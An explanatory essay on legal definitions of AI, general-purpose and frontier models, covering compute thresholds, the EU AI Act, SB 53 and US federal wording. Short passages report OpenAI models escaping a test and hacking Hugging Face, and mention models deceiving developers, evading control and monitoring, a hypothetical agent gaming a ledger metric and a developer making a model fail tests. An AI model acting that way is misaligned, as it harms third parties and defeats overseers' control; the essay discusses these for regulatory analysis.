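The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" covers both a spam filter and the most powerful language model, so lawmakers cannot use it to single out the language model for special duties. From 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States added a second category for such models. They defined it without reference to objectives, using how many different things a model can do, how well it does them and how much computing power its training took.

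Much of the wording comes from researchers at Stanford University, who coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The European Parliament included a version of this definition in its June 2023 text of the AI Act. EU negotiators later chose another term, but a 2025 California statute uses the Parliament's wording almost unchanged.

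### Four definitions

Article 3(63) of the final AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model. A developer can therefore no longer escape all duties by not stating what its model is for, as it could have under the 2021 draft. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

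Providers of these models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other evidence, such as its number of users.

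In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a narrower category, the "dual-use foundation model". The model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make biological and other weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was still covered if it had safety filters.

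It is hard to know in advance which models fit that description, so the order also set a temporary threshold for reporting to the government. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the government had adopted a permanent test.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds up its scope in steps:

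1. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
3. A *frontier developer* has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
4. A *large frontier developer* also had annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

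Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some smaller models produced by "knowledge distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of these tests with California's. Illinois has since enacted a law of the same type, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American think tank AEI.

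| Text | Generality | Capability | Computing or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose AI model | "significant generality"; many distinct tasks | Performs those tasks "competently" | None in the definition; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk |
| Executive Order 14110 | Broad data; many contexts | High performance at dangerous tasks | Tens of billions of parameters; 10^26 for interim reporting |
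| SB 53, frontier model | Broad data; designed for general output; adaptable | None | More than 10^26 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Follows California | None | More than 10^26 |

The Californian definition reintroduces purpose by requiring that a model be "designed" for generality of output, which depends on what the developer intended. A company could train a very large model, market it as a programming tool and argue that it never designed the model for general use. The argument would probably fail if the model also writes poems and ranks job applicants, since the developer could hardly have been unaware of this. The European test avoids the argument because it depends on what the model can do.

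### How the operations add up

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written FLOP, for floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb is that a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens of text, takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

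The European Commission used training compute to make "significant generality" easier to apply. In guidelines published in July 2025, it treated a model as general-purpose, as an indication, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For a model with one billion parameters, the sum is as follows:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

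A model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. With the same amount of text, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations, and one with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26. GPT-3, the first commercial general-purpose language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is a little below that, which seems reasonable.

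The 10^23 threshold in the Commission's guidelines fits less well with recital 98 of the AI Act, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. A one-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^23 operations, which is an enormous amount for a model that small. The guidelines therefore leave out many models that the recital might include. GPT-2, for example, had 1.5 billion parameters, but its training took far fewer than 10^23 operations. The Commission had considered a lower threshold, 10^22, when it consulted on the guidelines in April 2025.

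The figure is only an indication because a narrow skill can also take a lot of computing to train. The guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, which isn't general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 operations. A chess model isn't either. A model below the figure can still count if it is general enough. Most companies can use the figure without having to argue about what generality means, but that question remains open for unusual models.

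### Trying to measure generality itself

Researchers had been looking for a more direct test since the Council's drafts of 2022. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) compared the Council's definition with several alternatives in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*. They thought the Council's definition, which described systems that their provider intends for "generally applicable functions", might cover methods as simple as linear regression. They cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups considered their systems general-purpose and another 13% weren't sure.

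Gutierrez and four colleagues proposed an alternative in 2022. They defined a general-purpose system as one that can do a range of distinct tasks, either as it stands or after adaptation, including some for which its developer had not "intentionally and specifically trained" it. The last condition excludes a phone app that bundles a translator, a spell-checker and a calculator, because its makers built each function on purpose. A chat assistant that ranks job applicants can meet the condition, since its developer may never have trained it for that task. The missing objective, which caused difficulty under the 2021 draft, therefore becomes a defining feature of general-purpose systems.

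All of these definitions depend on what counts as a distinct task. Uuk and colleagues examined four ways to determine whether a system can do enough distinct tasks to qualify.

*Quantity* means counting the tasks on an official list that a model can do. An adviser at The Future Society, a think tank, had suggested a minimum of about ten. But the count depends on the list. O*NET, a database of American occupations, contains about 19,500 task statements but only about 300 broader work activities. It lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so a model that can do one is counted as doing two. Officials would also have to keep adding tasks as new products appeared.

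*Performance* is how well the system does each task. A simple autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but it would do it badly. Standard tests can detect this if regulators choose the tests and set a pass mark. A developer that wanted to stay outside the rules would then have a reason to make its model fail them.

*Adaptability* is how easily a system takes on a new task, for instance after a few examples in a prompt. Unlike a test based on a product's stated purpose, a test of adaptability can capture what the system does outside that purpose. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had customised GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found prompts that got the model to do other things.

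*Emergence* refers to abilities that appear only when developers train a larger model or use more data. Because of emergence, nobody can list a model's tasks in advance. It also makes a poor legal test, because a regulator may not discover an ability until someone tries the right input, and failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Uuk and colleagues suggested that passing an agreed threshold on any one of the four should be enough, although they preferred using them together. The final AI Act combines the first two in the phrase "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", but it doesn't define a distinct task or specify how many make a wide range.

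In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues proposed assessing models by their cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and planning, and judging generality by how broadly a model is competent across them. This approach should stay useful longer than a list of tasks, because new products create new tasks much more often than they require new mental abilities. It would also be more work for the regulator, who would have to design a good test for each ability, decide how much competence is enough and repeat the work whenever a model changes. A start-up could find out much more quickly whether the law applies to it under a compute threshold, because it can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens by six.

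### Claude models below California's line

By the end of 2026, there was evidence that a threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer picked out the most capable models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the average penalty for predicting text badly. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records.

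Whether those models fall below California's threshold depends on which training Anthropic counted. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If Anthropic had counted only pre-training, the total under SB 53 could be well above 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. On that basis, Anthropic's count is close to the count under SB 53, and most of the year's Claude models are probably not "frontier models" under that law.

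Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the line, and "most" leaves room for a few. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply to frontier models, so they would not apply to a Claude model below the line, even if it outperformed a rival's model above it. A company that trained only models below the line could stay outside the statute completely, whatever its revenue.

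The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower than California's 10^26, so it would still cover a model that fell slightly short of California's. It is also easier to correct, because it creates a presumption about a model's capabilities and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. California uses 10^26 to define a frontier model, so a model trained with half as many operations is not a frontier model, even if it is very dangerous.

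### The case for counting, and the case against

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can tell early whether its model is likely to reach it. The company has to plan and pay for the training run, so it can estimate the total compute before the run begins. Capability can't be tested until there is a model, and by then the model may already be dangerous. A model may have no objective or intended purpose until a customer thinks of one, as with the teacher's essay-marking model.

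SB 53 makes such practical advantages part of the criteria for reviewing its definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Few older definitions came with a timetable for replacing them. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. But it can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act.

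Compute does well on the first two of these standards and less well on the third. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would have put them above California's threshold. After Kaplan's article, he revised the estimate to well below that. Both figures are one commenter's guesses, but they show how an informed outsider working from prices and hardware can misjudge whether a model exceeds a threshold. A regulator would need the company's own records. The unit is also inexact, because newer chips can do the same sums faster and more cheaply with shorter, less precise numbers, and SB 53 counts each such operation the same as a more precise one.

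The most serious objection is that the threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a company could match today's 10^26 model in three years with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes the efficiency of Anthropic's models to rapid algorithmic progress. With such progress, a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models. Lowering it would cover them, but also many weaker models trained by less efficient companies.

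Distillation creates a similar gap. Suppose a developer uses a model with a trillion parameters to write a trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 10 billion parameters on that text. Training the small model takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the Commission's lowest threshold of 10^23. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10^24, since the large model needs two operations per parameter for each token. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards training compute, so the small model is well above the threshold under the European method. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. It counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a newly trained small model is arguably not a modification of the large one. New York's original bill covered this case by naming distillation, although drafters would have had to keep updating the law to cover new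 techniques.

Training compute also doesn't measure how a model is used after release. Many recent models give better answers when they can work through more intermediate steps, and an agent can run for hours, try several approaches and call on copies of itself. Two shops might use the same model, one to answer the occasional e-mail and the other to run the whole business day and night. The second use creates many more chances for damage, but the model falls on the same side of a training-compute threshold in both shops, because the threshold was never meant to distinguish between uses.

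A limit based on pretraining loss, the value that the training objective reaches, would not solve these problems. It would measure a result instead of the effort that went in, but it would ignore reinforcement learning. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The comparison between companies is rough, because they measure loss on different data. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models' abilities with checks on whether they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building new models.

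Compute thresholds are therefore much better for deciding whom to examine first than for deciding who is safe to ignore, and SB 53 uses its threshold for both. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Why the older definition stayed

None of these laws dropped the objectives-based definition of AI, and California's SB 53 builds its new category, the frontier model, on it. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a type of foundation model, which is a type of "artificial intelligence model". The law defines that last term with the OECD's 2023 wording, including "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD wrote those words for AI systems, so California has applied a definition of the whole product to one of its components. This probably does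 no harm, because a language model has implicit objectives in the OECD's sense before anyone builds a product around it.

Executive Order 14110 had a similar structure but used an older definition of AI, from the 2020 federal statute, which refers to "human-defined objectives". It defined an AI model as a component that implements AI. Someone who read "human-defined" narrowly could have argued that the order's most important rules did not cover the general-purpose models they were written for. But the order also described dual-use foundation models in detail, which would have made that argument very hard to win.

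The AI Act connects the two categories more loosely. It applies to both AI systems and general-purpose AI models but never defines "AI model", so a provider's duties for the model don't depend on identifying an objective for it. Once a company builds the model into a chat assistant, the Act's rules on systems apply to the assistant only if it meets the definition of an AI system.

Generality and compute could not replace the older definition because most regulated AI is small and narrow. A program that scores credit applications or screens CVs may need only minutes of training on a laptop. If the AI Act had covered only models trained with more than 10^23 operations, it would have excluded most of the high-risk systems its drafters had in mind, along with tools such as COMPAS. It would also have excluded the spam filter, though that would have been uncontroversial.

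For the chat assistant and the shop agent, the new category adds duties for the company that trained the underlying model, but not for the manager who ranks applicants or the owner of the shop, because neither trained a model. This fills part of the gap left by intended purpose, since the model must now be documented and sometimes tested even if its developer never mentioned hiring or shopkeeping. How the EU treats the finished assistant or agent is a separate matter.

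A law can cover a model without covering everything the model does. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 53 had not covered the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" may explain why. Most branches of the definition require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars in damage. The remaining branch covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. A break-in at another company can easily fall outside all of these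 branches, however many operations were used to train the model.

The same part of the statute deals with goals rather well. Its list of catastrophic risks includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and committing theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. These describe conduct, so a regulator need not prove that the model had the objective of escaping or stealing. These provisions would not help a supplier cheated by the shop's haggling agent unless the losses were enormous.

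California may soon rely less on its threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards for all AI companies, order the shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency and be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature applies standards to every AI company, the 10^26 threshold will no longer determine who has to follow them. Unless the legislature writes a new definition, that would depend on who makes an "artificial intelligence model", and therefore on the OECD's wording about objectives.

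## American law keeps two generations of wording, 2023 to 2026

California based the definition of AI in SB 53 on the OECD's 2023 wording, but Congress has not changed the federal definition it copied from the 2019 wording. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* still defines AI, in paragraph (3), as a system that can produce certain outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Other federal texts use an even older definition, the list of five kinds of AI in section 238(g) of the 2018 defence act.

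### Both federal definitions outlast a change of president

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took its definition of AI from section 9401(3). Three days after revoking that order in January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new AI policy and cited the same section for its definition. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nathan Walker counts six executive orders from the two presidents that use this definition. Only Order 14110 also defined generative AI, and that definition lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

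The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which gives federal agencies instructions on the president's behalf, uses section 238(g) instead. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, OMB sets rules for agencies' own use of AI and adds four points of "technical context" to the definition:

- AI includes machine learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI, among other fields.
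- It excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that people defined.
- No system is too simple to count.
- A system can count with or without human oversight.

For a federal agency, a chat assistant is therefore AI whatever its objectives are. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviewed one hundred official definitions and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used one so broad that it would cover a basic calculator. The OMB memorandum's definition excludes a calculator because people wrote all of the calculator's rules, but it probably includes a regression that predicts students' weight from twenty measurements.

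Walker thinks OMB cited the wrong definition. But OMB was carrying out the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which by Walker's own account also uses the 2018 definition in section 238(g). Congress had chosen the 2018 text again almost two years after enacting the newer definition in section 9401(3). OMB had already used section 238(g) in *M-21-06* in November 2020, weeks before section 9401(3) became law.

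The choice matters less than it might, because the strictest rules in M-25-21 depend on how an agency uses AI. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. If the manager with forty CVs worked for a federal agency and relied mainly on the assistant's ranking, the rules would probably apply. The agency itself would have to state and record the AI's "intended purpose", so the gap in the EU's first draft would not arise even if the developer had never mentioned hiring.

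The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has combined the two definitions. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Definitions* quotes section 9401(3), attaches the technical context that OMB wrote for section 238(g), and adds "agentic AI" to the list of included fields. HUD evidently saw no conflict between agents and "human-defined objectives", though the addition suggests that someone thought readers might see one.

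### What a citation copies

Drafters cite existing definitions to save work and keep terms consistent. According to Cavello and colleagues, section 238(g) is the definition that lawmakers most often cite unchanged. But a definition written for one purpose may not suit another. Section 238(g) is broad, which suited defence budgeting, and a later law that cites it will be just as broad, even if that law imposes duties on companies.

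A citation can also preserve an older definition after the cited text changes. When a statute cites another by section number, American courts presume that it adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute became law. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). A reference to a general body of law normally follows later changes. Congress can override the presumption by citing a section "as amended", and courts may find other evidence of what Congress intended.

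Under the rule, if Congress rewrote section 9401(3) next year, laws that already cited it might keep the phrase "human-defined objectives", while later laws citing it would use the new wording. Two statutes with identical citations could then define AI differently. Executive orders are easier to change, because a president can issue a new one.

Agencies once had more room to interpret an outdated phrase. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now have to find the best reading themselves, although an agency's reasoning may persuade them. If a regulator announced that "human-defined" includes objectives a system infers from data, a company challenging that view would now only have to convince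 a judge that another reading is better, whereas under *Chevron* it would have had to show that the regulator's reading was unreasonable.

In his introduction to the handbook, Nicholas Garcia concludes that lawmakers can no longer leave these definitions to agencies. That slightly overstates the point, because the Court accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term, although section 9401(3) does not do so. OMB's technical context is still fairly safe from legal challenge, since M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no obligations for the public that a company could contest.

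### Three states take the newer words

Laws in Colorado, California and Texas define AI without the older phrase "human-defined". Colorado's SB 24-205 became law in May 2024, six months after the OECD revised its definition. California followed that September with AB 2885, which put a single definition of AI into several of the state's legal codes. Texas enacted its Responsible AI Governance Act in June 2025.

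| Text | Words about objectives | Outputs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g), 2018 | "achieves goals", in one alternative of five | No list | In force; used in M-25-21 |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), 2021 | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | In force; used in Executive Order 14179 |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | "any explicit or implicit objective" | Also content | Replaced before its duties began |
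| California AB 2885, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Any that can influence an environment | In force |
| Texas, 2025 | "any explicit or implicit objective" | Also content | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | None | Predictions, rankings, scores and others used in decisions about people | Main provisions start on 1 January 2027 |

The agent that haggles on the shop agent's behalf counts as AI under all three states' definitions of 2024 and 2025, as it does under the OECD's text. The word "any" in the Colorado and Texas definitions also removes the suggestion that somebody must have decided on a "set" of objectives beforehand. California's definition has a small flaw, because its description of a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" is easy to misread in the same way as the phrase on autonomy in the EU's AI Act.

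Texas dropped human aims from its definition of AI, but its prohibitions depend heavily on them. For example, the Texas act forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on different groups is not enough by itself to prove intent. Suppose the shop agent learned to reject applicants from one neighbourhood because workers from there had tended to leave early. The agent would be AI under the act, but the owner would probably not have broken that rule, because the owner never wanted this result.

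In the slides *Defining "AI"*, University of Colorado law professor Kaminski observes that legal definitions of AI are often broad and that the "gatekeeping" happens elsewhere in the law. Texas is a clear example, since its broad definition determines very little about who is liable.

### Colorado replaces its law before the duties begin

From 30 June 2026, Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), created a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's act, claiming that it might force models to "produce false results".

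Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side on 24 April 2026. According to LawFuel, a legal news site, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the act's diversity provisions violated equal protection. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge granted a joint motion to stay enforcement.

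On 14 May, Colorado's governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The bill drops the term "artificial intelligence system" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. It defines this as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition doesn't mention objectives, and the bill excludes spam filters by name.

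A chat assistant that ranks job applicants meets this definition. The bill exempts some general chat tools, but only if nobody intends them to be used in important decisions and the terms of use forbid such use. The manager intends to use the assistant that way, so the exemption probably doesn't apply and the employer has to notify applicants. The developer has to supply documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the assistant for such decisions. The developer's intended use for its product therefore still helps determine who has which duties under the new law, but the employer's duties don't depend on it.

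The replacement's main provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, as the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) confirmed in July. Read literally, the repeal of the 2024 act also waits until that date, so the act would apply for six months after 30 June. But the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes that the 2024 act will not take effect, and the stay had already stopped its enforcement. In practice, neither law's main duties apply to companies in Colorado in December 2026. The dispute that ended the 2024 act concerned discrimination, and the Justice Department's reported argument did not depend on the phrase "explicit or implicit objective".

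### How a court could read "human-defined objectives"

Suppose Congress required every seller of AI, as defined in section 9401(3), to register with a federal agency, and the developers of the chat assistant and the shop agent refused. They would first argue for the narrow reading of the text, in which the objectives are a list of goals settled in advance. The section also mentions "human-based inputs" separately from objectives, and courts often assume that a legislature uses different words for different things. A company could therefore argue that a user's prompt is an input and not an objective. HUD defines a prompt as "the input provided to an AI System", which gives this argument some support.

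But one message can contain both input and an objective. When the manager pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best ten, the CVs are plainly input and the request states an objective. Nothing in the section prevents a court from treating the request itself as both. Because the section uses the word "can", the developer would also have to deny that its assistant is able to work towards goals that people set, an ability it almost certainly advertises.

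The word "can" also resolves most of the difficulty with agents. The section requires a system to be able to make decisions for *some* set of human-defined objectives, so people need not have defined every objective it pursues. An agent that can run a shop at its owner's request has the necessary ability, even if it also chooses its own intermediate goals. The haggling agent has it too, as long as a person could have given it the instructions it received from the shop agent. On this reading, the court would not need to trace the chain of instructions.

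The developers could object that this makes "human-defined" almost meaningless, that the OECD must have deleted the phrase for a reason, and that Congress has had since 2023 to do the same but has not. These objections have some force, but courts are usually cautious about drawing conclusions from Congress's inaction, and an international organisation's decision in 2023 is weak evidence of what American legislators meant in 2020.

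A statute's words keep the meaning they had when it passed, but they can apply to things invented later. The Supreme Court made this point in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), a case about whether stock options count as "money remuneration". So arguing that Congress had never seen such agents would not help much either.

The purpose of the 2020 act also favours the broad reading. Congress wanted to coordinate AI research across the government, and excluding general-purpose models would leave out much of the field. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, calls for "AI agents to test new hypotheses". The order does not define AI, but it evidently treats agents as AI.

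The developers might have a better chance if the registration law carried criminal penalties, because they could then invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A judge might hesitate to adopt a reading that gives "human-defined" so little effect, but the developers would probably still lose the argument about objectives. The maker of a program that only generates pictures would have a better argument, because the section doesn't list content among the outputs.

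None of this appears to have reached a court. Walker's account of how the 2020 definition has fared covers executive orders, state laws and industry support, but no lawsuits or enforcement actions. In the same handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton writes that section 238(g) has had no significant judicial interpretation either. The old wording has therefore probably done little practical harm so far. One likely reason is that most of the texts using it direct federal officials, who, unlike a company facing a fine, have little to gain from proving that their software isn't AI.

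### Walker's amendment

Walker wants Congress to update section 9401(3) because agents "are increasingly designed to define their own intentions". His definition would cover a system that acts for "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". It would also include generating among the things a system can do, mention varying levels of autonomy, and state that AI may include both general-purpose and narrow technologies.

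The word "indirect" fits goals that an agent derives from an instruction. The shop's owner asked for a profit, so the search for a cheaper supplier serves an objective the owner defined indirectly. The haggling agent's instructions also come indirectly from the owner.

The amendment works less well for goals that a system picks up in training. If the shop agent has learned to aim for a healthy figure in the ledger instead of real profit, it is hard to say that a person defined this goal, even indirectly. If choosing the training data and rewards counts as defining it indirectly, then every objective of every trained system is indirectly human-defined, and the phrase excludes nothing. If it doesn't count, the amendment could leave out the agents that most clearly have goals of their own, which is the problem Walker set out to solve. The existing word "can" would usually keep those agents within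 the definition, but it does so under the present text as well.

Walker also argues that Congress must align its definition with the OECD's current one. His amendment moves closer to the OECD's wording on autonomy and generated content but keeps the phrase about objectives that the OECD removed. Copying the OECD's "explicit or implicit objectives" would cover learned goals more simply.

His other changes are more useful. Adding generation would cover systems that produce pictures and poems, and the sentence about general-purpose technologies would defeat the argument that a chat assistant falls outside the law because it has too many uses. Congress would still have to decide what happens to older laws that cite the section, and whether to replace section 238(g) at the same time.

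### Bills to override state law

Recent federal bills still use both definitions. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), introduced in the House in September, would temporarily block certain state laws that restrict AI. It takes its definition from section 5002 of the 2020 act, which has the same text as section 9401(3). Senator Marsha Blackburn's Senate AI bill, which also has a section on overriding state law, cites section 5002 as well. An amendment drafted in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), which includes antitrust provisions, uses the older definition in section 238(g).

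A narrow reading of "human-defined objectives" can keep a developer's agent outside a regulatory statute, but under a federal bill that overrides state law, it can leave the agent open to state regulation. If the agent falls outside the bill's definition, the ban on state regulation may not protect its developer. The developer would then argue that people do define the agent's objectives, while a state such as Texas, whose own definition has no such requirement, could argue that they don't. The same company might make the opposite argument to a federal regulator.

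Drafters can reduce this risk by not relying on the definition of AI alone. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate struck from a budget bill on 1 July (Hung, 2026). The moratorium also used the separate concept of an "automated decision system", according to the timeline in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues. It might therefore have blocked a state rule on hiring software even if no one could identify the software's objectives.

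The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, instead distinguishes between developing AI and using it. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but leave them free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Colorado could probably still make an employer tell applicants that a chat assistant had ranked them. Colorado's documentation duties for developers would be harder to classify, because they apply to companies that build the technology but depend on what use those companies sell it for.

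## Europe applies its wording to assistants and agents, 2025 to 2026

The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025, along with the Act's first bans. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). Companies therefore needed to know whether their software met the definition. The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the definition.

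### Explicit and implicit objectives

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, and the fourth is objectives. Paragraph 24 defines explicit objectives as "clearly stated goals that are directly encoded by the developer", such as a cost function to minimise or a reward to maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They can come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings.

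This differs slightly from the OECD's account, which places a language model's objective in its data even though the developer writes down a training formula. Under the Commission's wording, that formula is an explicit objective, so a language model has at least one explicit and one implicit objective. Either is enough to meet the definition, so the disagreement has no practical effect.

The reference to behaviour is useful for agents because a regulator who wants to know what the shop agent is pursuing can look at its orders and refunds, without examining the model's parameters or the developer's e-mails. But the same orders can fit more than one goal. A regulator who had to prove which goal the agent pursued would need a method, and the Commission does not offer one.

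The Commission's examples of software outside the definition also suggest that the objectives clause excludes very little. They include a program that always predicts a share's historical average price, one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and a chess program that searches ahead using human-written scoring rules. Each has an objective that anyone could state, but the Commission excludes them because it considers their analysis or learning too limited. The chess example is hard to reconcile with the OECD's view that Deep Blue was AI, and with the Commission's own list of AI techniques, which includes "search and optimisation methods". The Commission's examples of AI include language models and a spam filter trained on labelled messages.

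### The office assistant

Recital 12 of the Act states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose but doesn't explain how. In paragraph 25 of its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the European Commission describes objectives as "internal to the system", meaning the goals of the tasks it performs and their results. The intended purpose is "externally oriented" and includes the setting in which people are meant to use the system.

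The Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, which could require documents in a particular format and questions limited to that department's field. An assistant can achieve its objective without fulfilling its purpose, for example if it answers the sales team's questions correctly from last year's price list when the team needs current prices.

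In this example, somebody chose the documents, the department and the type of question in advance. Suppose the manager from the hiring case puts forty CVs in the folder and asks for the best ten. The distinction still describes part of this quite well. The assistant's internal goal is still to answer accurately from the documents, but the manager is now using it for something on the Act's high-risk list.

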